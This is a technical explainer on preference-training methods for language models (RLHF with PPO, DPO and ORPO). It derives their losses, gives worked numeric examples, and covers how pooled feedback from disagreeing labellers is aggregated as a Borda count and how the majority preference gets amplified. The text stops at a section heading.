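# Limits of single-loss preference training (DPO and ORPO) on complex tasks and diverse feedback

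## What do DPO and ORPO collapse into one loss?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) train a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Both methods then make the language model more likely to write answers like the better ones by minimising a single supervised loss, a number that falls as the model's probabilities fit the recorded comparisons more closely. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to move the language model towards answers with high scores.

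DPO and ORPO need less compute than RLHF and are much easier to run. Researchers disagree about the drawbacks, especially on hard tasks (such as long proofs or programs that have to work) and with feedback from many people who want different things. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the single loss combines several simplifications, at least one of which RLHF also makes.

RLHF, DPO and ORPO are all post-training methods, used after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Lambert (2025) distinguishes three kinds of post-training in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and keep to a format. Preference fine-tuning adjusts style and qualities that people recognise more easily than they define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks whose answers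 a program can check. All three methods are forms of preference fine-tuning, but ORPO also does supervised fine-tuning at the same time.

### Two-stage RLHF, step by step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described what became the standard method. They used it to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

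The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 learned to reproduce the answers by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, meaning that it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible answers $y$ for each prompt $x$.

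Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is quicker than judging pairs one at a time, since four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Each pair, usually called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

From the pairs, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. They built it from the fine-tuned language model by removing the last layer, the one that predicts tokens. To turn comparisons into scores they needed an assumption about how scores produce choices, and they used the one that nearly everyone in the field uses, the Bradley–Terry model. On this assumption the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their two scores:

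$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the first answer scores 1 point more than the second, labellers should prefer it about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so answers scoring 5 and 4 get the same prediction as answers scoring 1 and 0. Gaps also add up. If answer A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the predicted preference for A over C is 88%, regardless of how labellers would actually judge that pair.

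Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula, which is equivalent to minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted them so that the answers the contractors wrote themselves had an average score of 0.

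The last step is the reinforcement learning, for which they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The roughly 31,000 prompts for this step carried no human labels at all; the reward model supplied all the feedback. Left to itself this process would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning:

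$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical and grows as they differ more. The setting $\beta$ determines how heavily this divergence is weighted against reward, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from.

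PPO needs one more network, a value function, which estimates the expected reward so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than that. Ouyang and colleagues initialized it with the reward model's parameters, and *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, describes the same method. The final step therefore uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The procedure is cumbersome, but labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

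### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, under certain assumptions, training the policy directly on preference pairs yields the policy that two-stage RLHF is meant to produce. Their derivation takes four steps.

It starts from the penalised objective above, unchanged. DPO does not propose a new goal.

The second step solves that objective on paper. Suppose the policy may be any probability distribution whatever. Then for a given reward function $r$ the best policy is

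$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this $\pi^*$ back into the objective. For each prompt the objective turns into $\beta \log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ wins. (Lambert writes out every line of the algebra.)

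For example, suppose there are only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The formula multiplies each probability by $e$ raised to the reward divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, this gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to $Z = 2.79$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the answer with the highest reward has gone from least likely to most likely. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, which are close to the reference model's.

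For a real language model nobody can use the formula in this direction, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. The third step therefore turns it round. Write $h_\pi(x, y)$ for the log ratio $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how far a policy $\pi$ has raised an answer's probability above the reference model's. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward then gives

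$$r(x, y) = \beta \, h_{\pi^*}(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so that anyone who knew the best policy could read the rewards off it. In the example, the third answer's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.53, and $\log(0.53/0.2)$ is about 0.97. Adding $\log 2.79$, which is about 1.03, gives back its reward of 2.

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, and the fourth step disposes of it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. In the example the second answer's log ratio is about −0.03 and the third's about 0.97. The gap is 1, just as it is between the true rewards, and the predicted preference is again 73%. What remains is a formula for human choices in which the policy and the reference model appear and the reward model does not. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$,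 ask for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \, h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_w) - \beta \, h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss from two-stage RLHF, with the reward model's score replaced by $\beta \, h_{\pi_\theta}$, or $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is called the implicit reward. DPO still fits a reward function to the comparisons, which Lambert stresses because people often miss it, but it doesn't use a separate network to do so.

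At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every pair. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and some updates later the policy gives the chosen answer twice its original probability and the rejected answer half its original probability, the implicit rewards are about 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss on that pair falls to 0.63. Each update pushes the log probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight of $\sigma$(implicit reward of rejected minus implicit reward of chosen). The weight is 0.5 at the start, approaches 1 on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, and shrinks towards 0 on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

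The rest of the derivation depends on an assumption in its second step, that the policy can be any distribution. In practice, this means the network must be able to represent the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function, some policy expresses it in log-ratio form, up to a constant per prompt that affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. But a transformer with a finite number of parameters can represent only some policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) states that if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward as an implicit reward, minimising the DPO loss finds that setting, and with it the RLHF policy. When the network cannot represent the best policy, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies.

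Exact equivalence also requires that people choose as Bradley–Terry predicts, and that there are enough comparisons, across enough different answers, to determine the scores. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reference model must also not favour the rejected answers too strongly, though the cancellation doesn't depend on this condition. When the condition fails, even the best policy for the penalised objective ranks a rejected answer above a chosen one, which seems a reason to worry about the objective that DPO and RLHF share.

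### How ORPO removes the reference model as well

DPO still needs an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning and a frozen reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, set out to drop both. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from a public preference dataset, and found that the probability it gave to the rejected answers rose nearly in step with the probability it gave to the chosen ones. Chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt share much of their subject, vocabulary and register, and a loss that only rewards imitation does not discourage the features found only in the rejected answers. Hong and colleagues therefore kept the imitation loss and added a mild penalty on the rejected answers.

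The penalty works with a likelihood averaged over the length of the answer. For an answer of $m$ tokens,

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

so $P_\theta$ is a typical per-token probability (strictly, the geometric mean). The averaging matters more than it may seem. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of around $10^{-30}$. For numbers that small, $1 - P$ is as good as 1, and odds and probabilities are the same thing. After averaging, $P_\theta$ is 0.5 and the odds are 1.

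The full loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer, $-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. The other term falls as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose the chosen answer has an averaged likelihood of 0.5 and the rejected one has 0.4. Their odds are 1 and 0.67, so the ratio is 1.5 and the odds-ratio term is 0.51. The supervised term is 0.69. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 when they trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and to 0.2 and 0.25 for two other models. At 0.1, the preference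 term contributes about 0.05 to a total of 0.74, so most of the loss comes from imitating the chosen answer.

ORPO needs no earlier SFT stage because the first term of its loss is the SFT loss. Training can start from a pretrained model that has not been instruction-tuned, and the model learns the task and the preferences together.

DPO needs a reference model because its loss measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Without one, DPO would have no implicit reward and no penalty for drifting from that point. ORPO needs no reference model because its loss compares the two answers' current likelihoods under the model being trained, and its supervised term steadies that model by drawing it towards preferred answers. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than ten preference losses, also treats the supervised term in methods of this type as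 the regulariser.

ORPO uses a ratio of odds rather than a ratio of probabilities because, Hong and colleagues argue, the latter penalizes the rejected answer too heavily when the model has not yet learned the domain. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5 and training aims for a gap of 1 inside the sigmoid. The rejected answer's probability would have to fall to 0.18 with a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.27 with a ratio of odds. A model that is still learning to write dialogue, for example, needs many of the tokens in the rejected answers, and the milder target reduces their probability less.

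ORPO's preference term closely resembles DPO's. Zhao and colleagues show that when the chosen answer leads by a small margin, the log odds ratio is close to the difference between the two length-averaged log probabilities, multiplied by $1/(1 - P_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. This is DPO with length averaging and no reference model, where the multiplier acts as a $\beta$ that varies from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues chose the loss for its sensible properties and did not derive it by solving the penalised objective for a best policy, so ORPO has no derived equivalence with RLHF. Lambert calls it inspired by DPO rather than derived from it.

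### What each method saves

RLHF with PPO has three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, and reinforcement learning. The last stage uses four networks and requires generating text throughout, because PPO trains on answers the current policy has just generated.

DPO has two training stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, and uses two networks, the policy and the reference model. It generates no text during training because the answers are already in the dataset, and the model only has to compute their probabilities. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO needed less computation than PPO and did at least as well on three tasks: controlling the sentiment of film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering single questions. On the summaries, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written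 reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

ORPO uses one training stage and one network. Hong and colleagues measure its saving over DPO in forward passes, each of which runs a network over an answer to compute the answer's probability. DPO needs four passes per pair of answers because it runs two models on each answer, while ORPO needs two. The actual saving is smaller than this difference because DPO's reference model never changes. One can run it over the whole dataset once, store the log probabilities, and unload it before training starts, which according to Lambert halves DPO's peak memory use. DPO then also trains with one network in memory, and ORPO saves only the separate SFT stage and the reference model's single run over the dataset.

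### Four simplifications that often travel together

DPO combines four separate simplifications. Critics and defenders often discuss them together, but a given objection usually concerns only one.

Most basically, DPO and ORPO give each answer a single score, which combines everything that makes it good (accuracy, tone, brevity, safety) and the preferences of everyone judging it. They model each choice between two answers by the gap between their scores. DPO's score is its implicit reward, and ORPO's is the log odds, which enter the sigmoid just as Bradley–Terry scores do. Ordinary two-stage RLHF also uses a single score. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' reward model outputs one scalar per answer for all of its labellers.

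Unlike RLHF, DPO and ORPO don't use a separate reward model. The network that generates the answers must also represent their scores, and no independent model is available to score new answers.

DPO is often trained on a fixed dataset by convention, but its loss does not require one. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling pairs from the reference model and having people label them, but add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from another model. This is still common. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their chosen answers from a large Qwen 3 model and their rejected answers from a very small one. In online DPO, the current policy writes new answers during training, a judge or reward model labels them, and the same loss applies. Two-stage RLHF combines fresh answers with labels that are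 usually fixed, because PPO always trains on new answers but the human labels behind the reward model have usually been collected by then. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

The merging of supervised and preference training, with no reference model, belongs to ORPO alone among the methods here.

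| Method | One score per answer | No separate reward model | Fixed dataset | No separate SFT stage or reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | Yes | No | Human labels usually; answers no | No |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes in the loss, though a reward model may label the new pairs | No | No |
| ORPO | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Experiments seldom vary one column at a time. A trial that compares DPO on a public dataset with PPO both removes the reward model and changes the source of the answers, so either could explain a gap in the results. Comparisons of ORPO with DPO have the same problem, and ORPO also averages over length, which is not one of the four. Zhao and colleagues list length averaging as a separate component, and one can add it to DPO without changing anything else.

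## What happens when the people giving feedback disagree?

A preference dataset usually pools many people's choices without recording who made which. Some of the disagreement is random error, as when a tired labeller clicks on the wrong answer. Some comes from heterogeneous preferences, which are systematic differences between people. For example, some readers consistently prefer long answers and others short ones, and more careful labelling would not remove this disagreement. DPO, ORPO and ordinary two-stage RLHF all give each answer a single score, so training has to merge these preferences, even if nobody has decided how.

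### One set of scores cannot describe a divided group

Suppose every labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but half of them score three answers X, Y and Z at 4, 2 and 0, while the other half score all three the same and pick at random. In the first half, 88% choose X over Y, so the rate across all labellers is 69%, the average of 88% and 50%. Y beats Z at the same rate. If one set of Bradley–Terry scores described all the labellers, the gap between X and Z would be the sum of the gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z, so X would beat Z 83% of the time. The actual rate is 74%, the average of 98% and 50%, and it couldn't exceed 75% even if everyone in the first half chose X. No single set of scores can therefore produce all three rates.

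Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry groups. Fitting one to the pooled choices still produces scores, but they are a compromise between the groups, one with a long history in voting theory.

### The compromise is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitted scores mean. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the model's input, and the labeller's identity is the most obvious case. Their main theorem concerns a reward model that can take any form and learns from unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs. Such a model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a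 labeller prefers the answer to an alternative:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

where $N$ is the number of answers. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower.

The reason lies in the loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

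The left side is the total win rate that the scores predict for an answer, and the right side is the total that labellers gave it. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so the answer with the higher average win rate must get the higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.) In the example above, the fitted scores are about 0.63, 0 and −0.63. They predict win rates of 65% for the two neighbouring pairs, which is too low, and 78% for X over Z, which is too high, but they get X's average win rate right.

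DPO minimises the same loss with its implicit reward in place of the score, so Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, this reward also orders answers by Borda count, with each alternative weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that DPO has exactly one optimal policy for any given mix of sampled answers, though that policy has no explicit formula in general. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of work on learned voting and allocation rules, that designers end up with Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

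If everyone gives the answers the same scores, Borda count ranks the answers in the order of those scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it also matches the order of average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people more than others do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, answers that include it lose four comparisons out of five. The count is the same even though the other 20% may depend on the information to afford college. In the researchers' model,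 each person picks whichever answer they like more. An answer's Borda count then equals its average percentile in people's individual rankings, so strength of feeling affects the count only through those percentiles.

Whether that is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that a rule catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and Borda count limits that influence. Voting theorists have long known that it has another weakness, which is that participants can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. A labeller who guesses which answer is the main rival to their favourite has a reason to mark that rival down in every comparison.

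### A worked example with three kinds of reader

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which labellers choose between short, medium and long summaries. There are three equal-sized groups of labellers, and each group follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own scores.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
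| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward. Group 1 chooses medium over long only 4.7% of the time, because its reward there is 3 points lower, while groups 2 and 3 each choose medium over long 73.1% of the time. Averaged across the three groups, medium beats long 50.3% of the time. The scores are symmetrical, so medium beats short by the same margin, and short and long tie. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count and DPO ranks it first, although no group likes it much.

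The sigmoid causes this reversal. Group 1 prefers long over medium three times as strongly as each of the other groups prefers medium over long. But a probability cannot go above 1, so a strong preference moves the pooled rate less than proportionally to its strength.

The margin is so small that it would take about 100,000 labels on a single pair to tell 50.3% from an even split with reasonable confidence. If the 4s in the table were 5s, medium would instead lose to both of the others, with 49.3%. Shirali and colleagues call the effect "mediocrity promotion", but it is weak here because the fitted gap between medium and the others is only 0.013 points. With a reference model that gives all three summaries equal probability and a beta of 0.1, the resulting policy writes medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. A policy trained on the average rewards would write medium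 summaries less than 2% of the time. The bigger problem is that DPO's fitted rewards barely reflect how much length matters to two of the groups.

A better-fitting model would not expose the problem either, because the pooled rates in this example (50.3%, 50.3% and 50%) happen to fit a single Bradley–Terry model perfectly. They look just like the choices of people with almost no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) discusses a related ambiguity, in which an even split may come from lasting differences between people or from labellers who had no preference but had to choose.

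Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to every continuous model of how scores produce choices. It holds with as few as two answers and two groups.

### The mix of answers can change the winner

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. This can change the ranking when people disagree, but not when they all agree on each answer's score, because a better answer then does better against any opponent.

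In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the labellers score answers X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them at 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 for X and 4 for Z, and narrowly beats X head to head. But X does better against Z, winning 57% of the time to Y's 52%. DPO ranks Y first if Z makes up 2% of the sampled answers and X and Y share the rest equally, but it ranks X first if Z's share rises to 4%. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this dependence on the mix, because the two mixes have different Borda counts even with infinitely many labels. In practice the mix depends on which models happened to write the answers, so the choice of models affects whose preferences count, though few people would think of it that way.

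Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens outside invented examples, using surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned towards neither party or declined to say (7%), and estimated a score for every option in each group. When all options are sampled equally, Borda count ranks the third of these options first, although it is only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" has the highest average score, and is the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of those without a party. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options is enough to change the Borda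 winner.

Shirali and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. Changing the mix of options could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them (20%) and the top choice for 136 (9%). In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability was enough. This suggests that the problem is real but affects a minority of questions, although answering a survey about one's own plans is rather different from judging a chatbot's replies. They also had to infer the scores from the answers, using a standard model of choice.

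### A small majority becomes a large one

The policy needs a probability for each answer, not only a ranking. The penalised objective behind both RLHF and DPO itself strongly affects these probabilities.

Suppose there are two possible answers to a prompt, the reference model gives them equal probability, and labellers prefer the first by 60% to 40%. Under Bradley–Terry the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the ratio of the two probabilities becomes

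$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = e^{(\log 1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With beta at 0.1, this is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a 60:40 split among people becomes a 98:2 split in the model's output.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the general form of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a proportion $p$ of raters prefers an answer, its probability under the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises $p$ to a power between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, an 80:20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

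Amplification can be useful when labels are noisy, because it works like a majority vote. If 40% of labellers have misread the question, most people would want the model to side with the majority nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot conversations from the AI company Anthropic, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to noise. Amplification is harder to defend on a question such as how best to reduce income inequality, where it would make 55% support for raising the minimum wage look nearly unanimous.

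The KL penalty rewards both variety in the policy's answers and answers that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which weights these separately, with $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness to the reference model. Equal weights give ordinary RLHF or DPO. In the 60:40 example, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 turns the split into 88:12 (odds of $1.5^5$), and an $\alpha$ of 1 keeps it at 60:40. When they trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF with this method, a middle setting worked best, since quality began to fall as $\alpha$ grew large. Their loss is still a single supervised loss on preference pairs, so a single-loss method can reduce amplification, which comes from the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

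The same calculation gives a different result for ORPO. In the simplest case, two one-token answers share all the probability, and labellers chose one in 60% of pairs and the other in 40%. ORPO's supervised term alone would copy this 60:40 split, and its odds-ratio term alone would settle at 55:45. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the sum of the two terms has its minimum near 59:41, so the majority preference is not amplified. This case is idealised, and a network trained on real data, where most pairs carry a single label, may not reach any of these optima. But the result suggests that ORPO preserves some disagreement that DPO's objective would remove, because ORPO also trains the model to imitate chosen answers.

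### A single reward model has the same problem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved their theorem for reward models, and Slocum and colleagues' formula describes the policy that both RLHF and DPO aim for. So a team that switched from DPO to ordinary two-stage RLHF would still aggregate preferences by Borda count, with the same sensitivity to the mix of answers and the same amplification. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang analyse PPO-based RLHF and DPO together in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for the same reason. Both methods assume a single preference model, so it isn't clear that either satisfies users even on average.

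*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) offers some small-scale evidence about reward models from a simulation of 60 raters, in three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The simulation generated 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. A single reward model for all raters matched their choices 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Sorting the comparisons into three clusters and fitting a model to each raised the match rate to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

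The result is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. The reward models were logistic regressions on fixed text embeddings, the test set contained only a quarter of the raters, and Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a policy. They also attribute the poor results to a majority dominating two minorities, which is odd because they assigned the same number of raters to each group.

Shirali and colleagues compared a reward model with DPO by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on prompts and answers from HH-RLHF. They replaced the original labels with the choices of three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A randomly chosen type labelled each pair of answers. The reward model's scores put two answers in the same order as the true average reward 89.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% for DPO's implicit reward.

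Disagreement may explain little of this large apparent loss from skipping the reward model. Using only labels on which all three types agreed, with a loss designed for such labels, raised both scores by 4.3 points, to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for DPO, so the 22-point gap did not change. The test also favours the reward model, because its scores have not yet been through reinforcement learning, whereas DPO's scores come from a finished policy.

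### What a direct loss cannot do

The methods differ in principle once developers know which group each label came from. Shirali and colleagues consider an ideal dataset in which one member of each group labels every pair. They look for a loss that trains the policy directly and is consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the policy that maximizes the average reward.

Such a loss exists. It keeps the pairs on which all the groups agree, throws away the rest, and applies the DPO loss with the implicit reward gap multiplied by the number of groups. The algebra behind it is short. If group $u$ sees a gap of $\Delta_u$ between two answers, the chance that every group prefers the first is the product of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ over the groups, and the chance that every group prefers the second is the product of $\sigma(-\Delta_u)$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$, dividing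 one product by the other gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y_1)}{P(\text{all prefer } y_2)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The odds among unanimous pairs therefore reveal the sum of the gaps, and with it the average.

In the summary example, all three groups prefer long to medium 6.9% of the time and medium to long 2.5% of the time. Among these unanimous pairs, long wins by 73% to 27%, which corresponds to a total gap of 1 point and an average gap of 0.33, the same as in the table. The method finds the right order, which DPO did not, but it discards more than 90% of the labels. The share discarded grows with the number of groups. If ten groups were each indifferent between two answers, they would all agree on only one pair in 512.

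Shirali and colleagues prove that any consistent direct loss has to ignore every pair that causes disagreement. The proof assumes that there are more than three groups, that everyone's preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and that the loss depends on the answers only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give them.

Separate reward models avoid this. A developer can fit one to each group using all of that group's labels, average their scores, relabel the dataset with the averages, and then run DPO on the new labels, all without reinforcement learning. This requires knowing the groups in advance and training and storing an additional model for each one. A direct loss has no place to keep several sets of scores before combining them. Ordinary RLHF could keep them at its reward-modeling stage, but it doesn't because it fits one reward model to everyone.

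The theorem also assumes that the average reward is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues defend this partly on technical grounds. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices. But a rule such as "maximise the score of the worst-off group" could favour a different answer after such a shift. They show that, among rules that combine the groups' scores for each answer, only weighted sums avoid this problem. They accept that the weights are for society to decide, and that a policymaker might have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

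### Recording who gave each label

Anonymous comparisons can't identify the average reward, so most proposed remedies collect more information. The least demanding one needs only pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person. DPO misestimates the average reward because the average of several sigmoids differs from the sigmoid of their average input, and to a first approximation the difference depends on how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person. Two labels from the same person help estimate that variation. For example, if half of all labellers choose a long response over a short one, the group is divided when those who do so once nearly always do so again, but indifferent when the repeat choices are as mixed as the first ones.

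Shirali and colleagues train a second model to estimate this variation and use it to correct DPO's predicted probabilities. They tested the correction in a small artificial world with 40 prompts, 40 possible answers and three types of user whose favourite answers lay at different points on a circle. Standard DPO favoured the answers in the middle, while the policy that was best on average favoured those on either side. The correction moved DPO's policy to the sides. The method is approximate, and a stronger correction than the theory prescribes did better still.

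Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning doesn't need rater identities, but it does need a reward model. It gives each answer a range of possible scores, such as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, so a wide spread marks an answer people may judge differently. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where the hidden difference was that some raters were instructed to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of an answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without using data that identified it. A cautious reward model that scored each answer near the bottom of its range rated a harmful reply above a safe one on 13% of prompts written to elicit harm, compared with 25% for a standard model, while accuracy on helpfulness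 fell from 68% to 66%.

### Asking people to choose among three answers

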